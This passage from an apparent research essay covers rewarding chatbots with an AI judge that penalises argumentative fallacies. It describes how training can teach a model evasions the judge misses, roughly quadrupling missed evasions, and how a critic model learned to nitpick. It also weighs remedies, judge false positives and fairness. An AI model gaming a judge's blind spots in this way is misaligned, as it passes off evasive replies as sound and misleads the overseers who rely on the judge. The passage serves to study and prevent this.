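A developer could detect the problem by having people read replies that the judge has passed. In this example, a sample of 50 such replies would contain about 4 evasions before training and 19 after. The developer could add the missed evasions to the judge's examples and train again, but the model may then learn others that the judge misses, so people would need to keep checking. Measuring progress with a second judge that isn't used for the reward would also help.

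A stronger restraint on drift limits the damage. With β = 1 instead of 0.1, the judge that catches 70% of evasions reduces the final evasion rate to 15% at a weight of 1, even if its mistakes are consistent. But training then also changes everything else about the model less.

The best remedy is to reduce the reward for evasion, for example by asking raters to check whether each reply answers the question or by retraining the reward model on altered pairs. If evasion earned only 0.05 more than a sound reply, training would multiply the odds of a missed evasion, relative to an unflagged sound reply, by 1.6 instead of 7.4. With the same judge, a weight of 1 and β = 0.1, the final rate of evasion would be about 12%. A penalty therefore works better alongside good preference data than in place of it.

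### Sound replies that look unfair

Judges can also apply fallacy labels too freely. In Mouchel and colleagues' study, GPT-4 labelled "Pay day loans are not good for people" a faulty generalisation. The statement is unsupported, but it doesn't generalise from a few cases. One of Musi and colleagues' parrots told the child that mentioning friends' new phones was an appeal to popularity. But the child could equally have a practical reason for mentioning them, for example if the friends use an app that the child's old phone can't run.

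Requiring the judge to quote the words at fault and name the duty they break should prevent some of these errors. For example, "Pay day loans are not good for people" breaks no duty until someone asks for a reason. A developer should also test the judge on fair moves that resemble unfair ones, such as correcting a false premise, asking users to support their own claims, or answering "it depends" and explaining what it depends on.

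Another option is to penalise only the breaches that the judge is most sure of. The judge might then catch 50% of evasions instead of 70%, and flag 2% of sound replies instead of 10%. The average loss for sound replies would fall by three quarters. But if the judge's mistakes were consistent, more evasions would always go unpenalised, and the final rate at a weight of 1 would rise from 38% to about 49%. A developer can't choose the threshold well without knowing whether the judge's mistakes are consistent.

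A chatbot that avoids every penalty may still be tiresome to talk to. It might begin each reply by restating the question, attach a source to every remark or announce which claims it is withdrawing. Kenton and colleagues' critic, rewarded for winning objections, learned to nitpick the wording of mathematics problems. To avoid this, the reward should penalise only the chatbot's own breaches and give no bonus for finding faults in the user's writing. The judge should also skip the checks when nobody has asked for a defence or disputed anything. The preference score helps because most people dislike pedantry and will mark it down.

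### Who decides what is fair?

Even a perfect judge would be applying somebody's standard. Ziegenbein and colleagues warn in their work on editing that such systems could be used for "tone policing", which would suppress passionate or culturally specific ways of arguing. This could most affect marginalised groups whose style differs from the norms in the training data. A reward based on duties avoids part of this problem, since a reply can answer or dodge a question in any tone. But people also disagree about duties. Thomas and colleagues' annotators often couldn't agree on whether a vague reply contained an answer, and some users may accept a hint where others would feel cheated.

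The right duties also depend on what the user wants. Someone preparing for a debate may want a chatbot that concedes nothing, and a patient may want one that volunteers every weakness in its advice. A developer could let users choose the chatbot's role, within limits, and give the judge different weights for each role.

Separate criteria and weights make it easier to dispute whose standard to use, but they don't settle the question, as Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge about their own method. If a developer published its weights, users could see, for example, that it penalised burden shifting heavily and selective evidence hardly at all, and could argue that this was a mistake.
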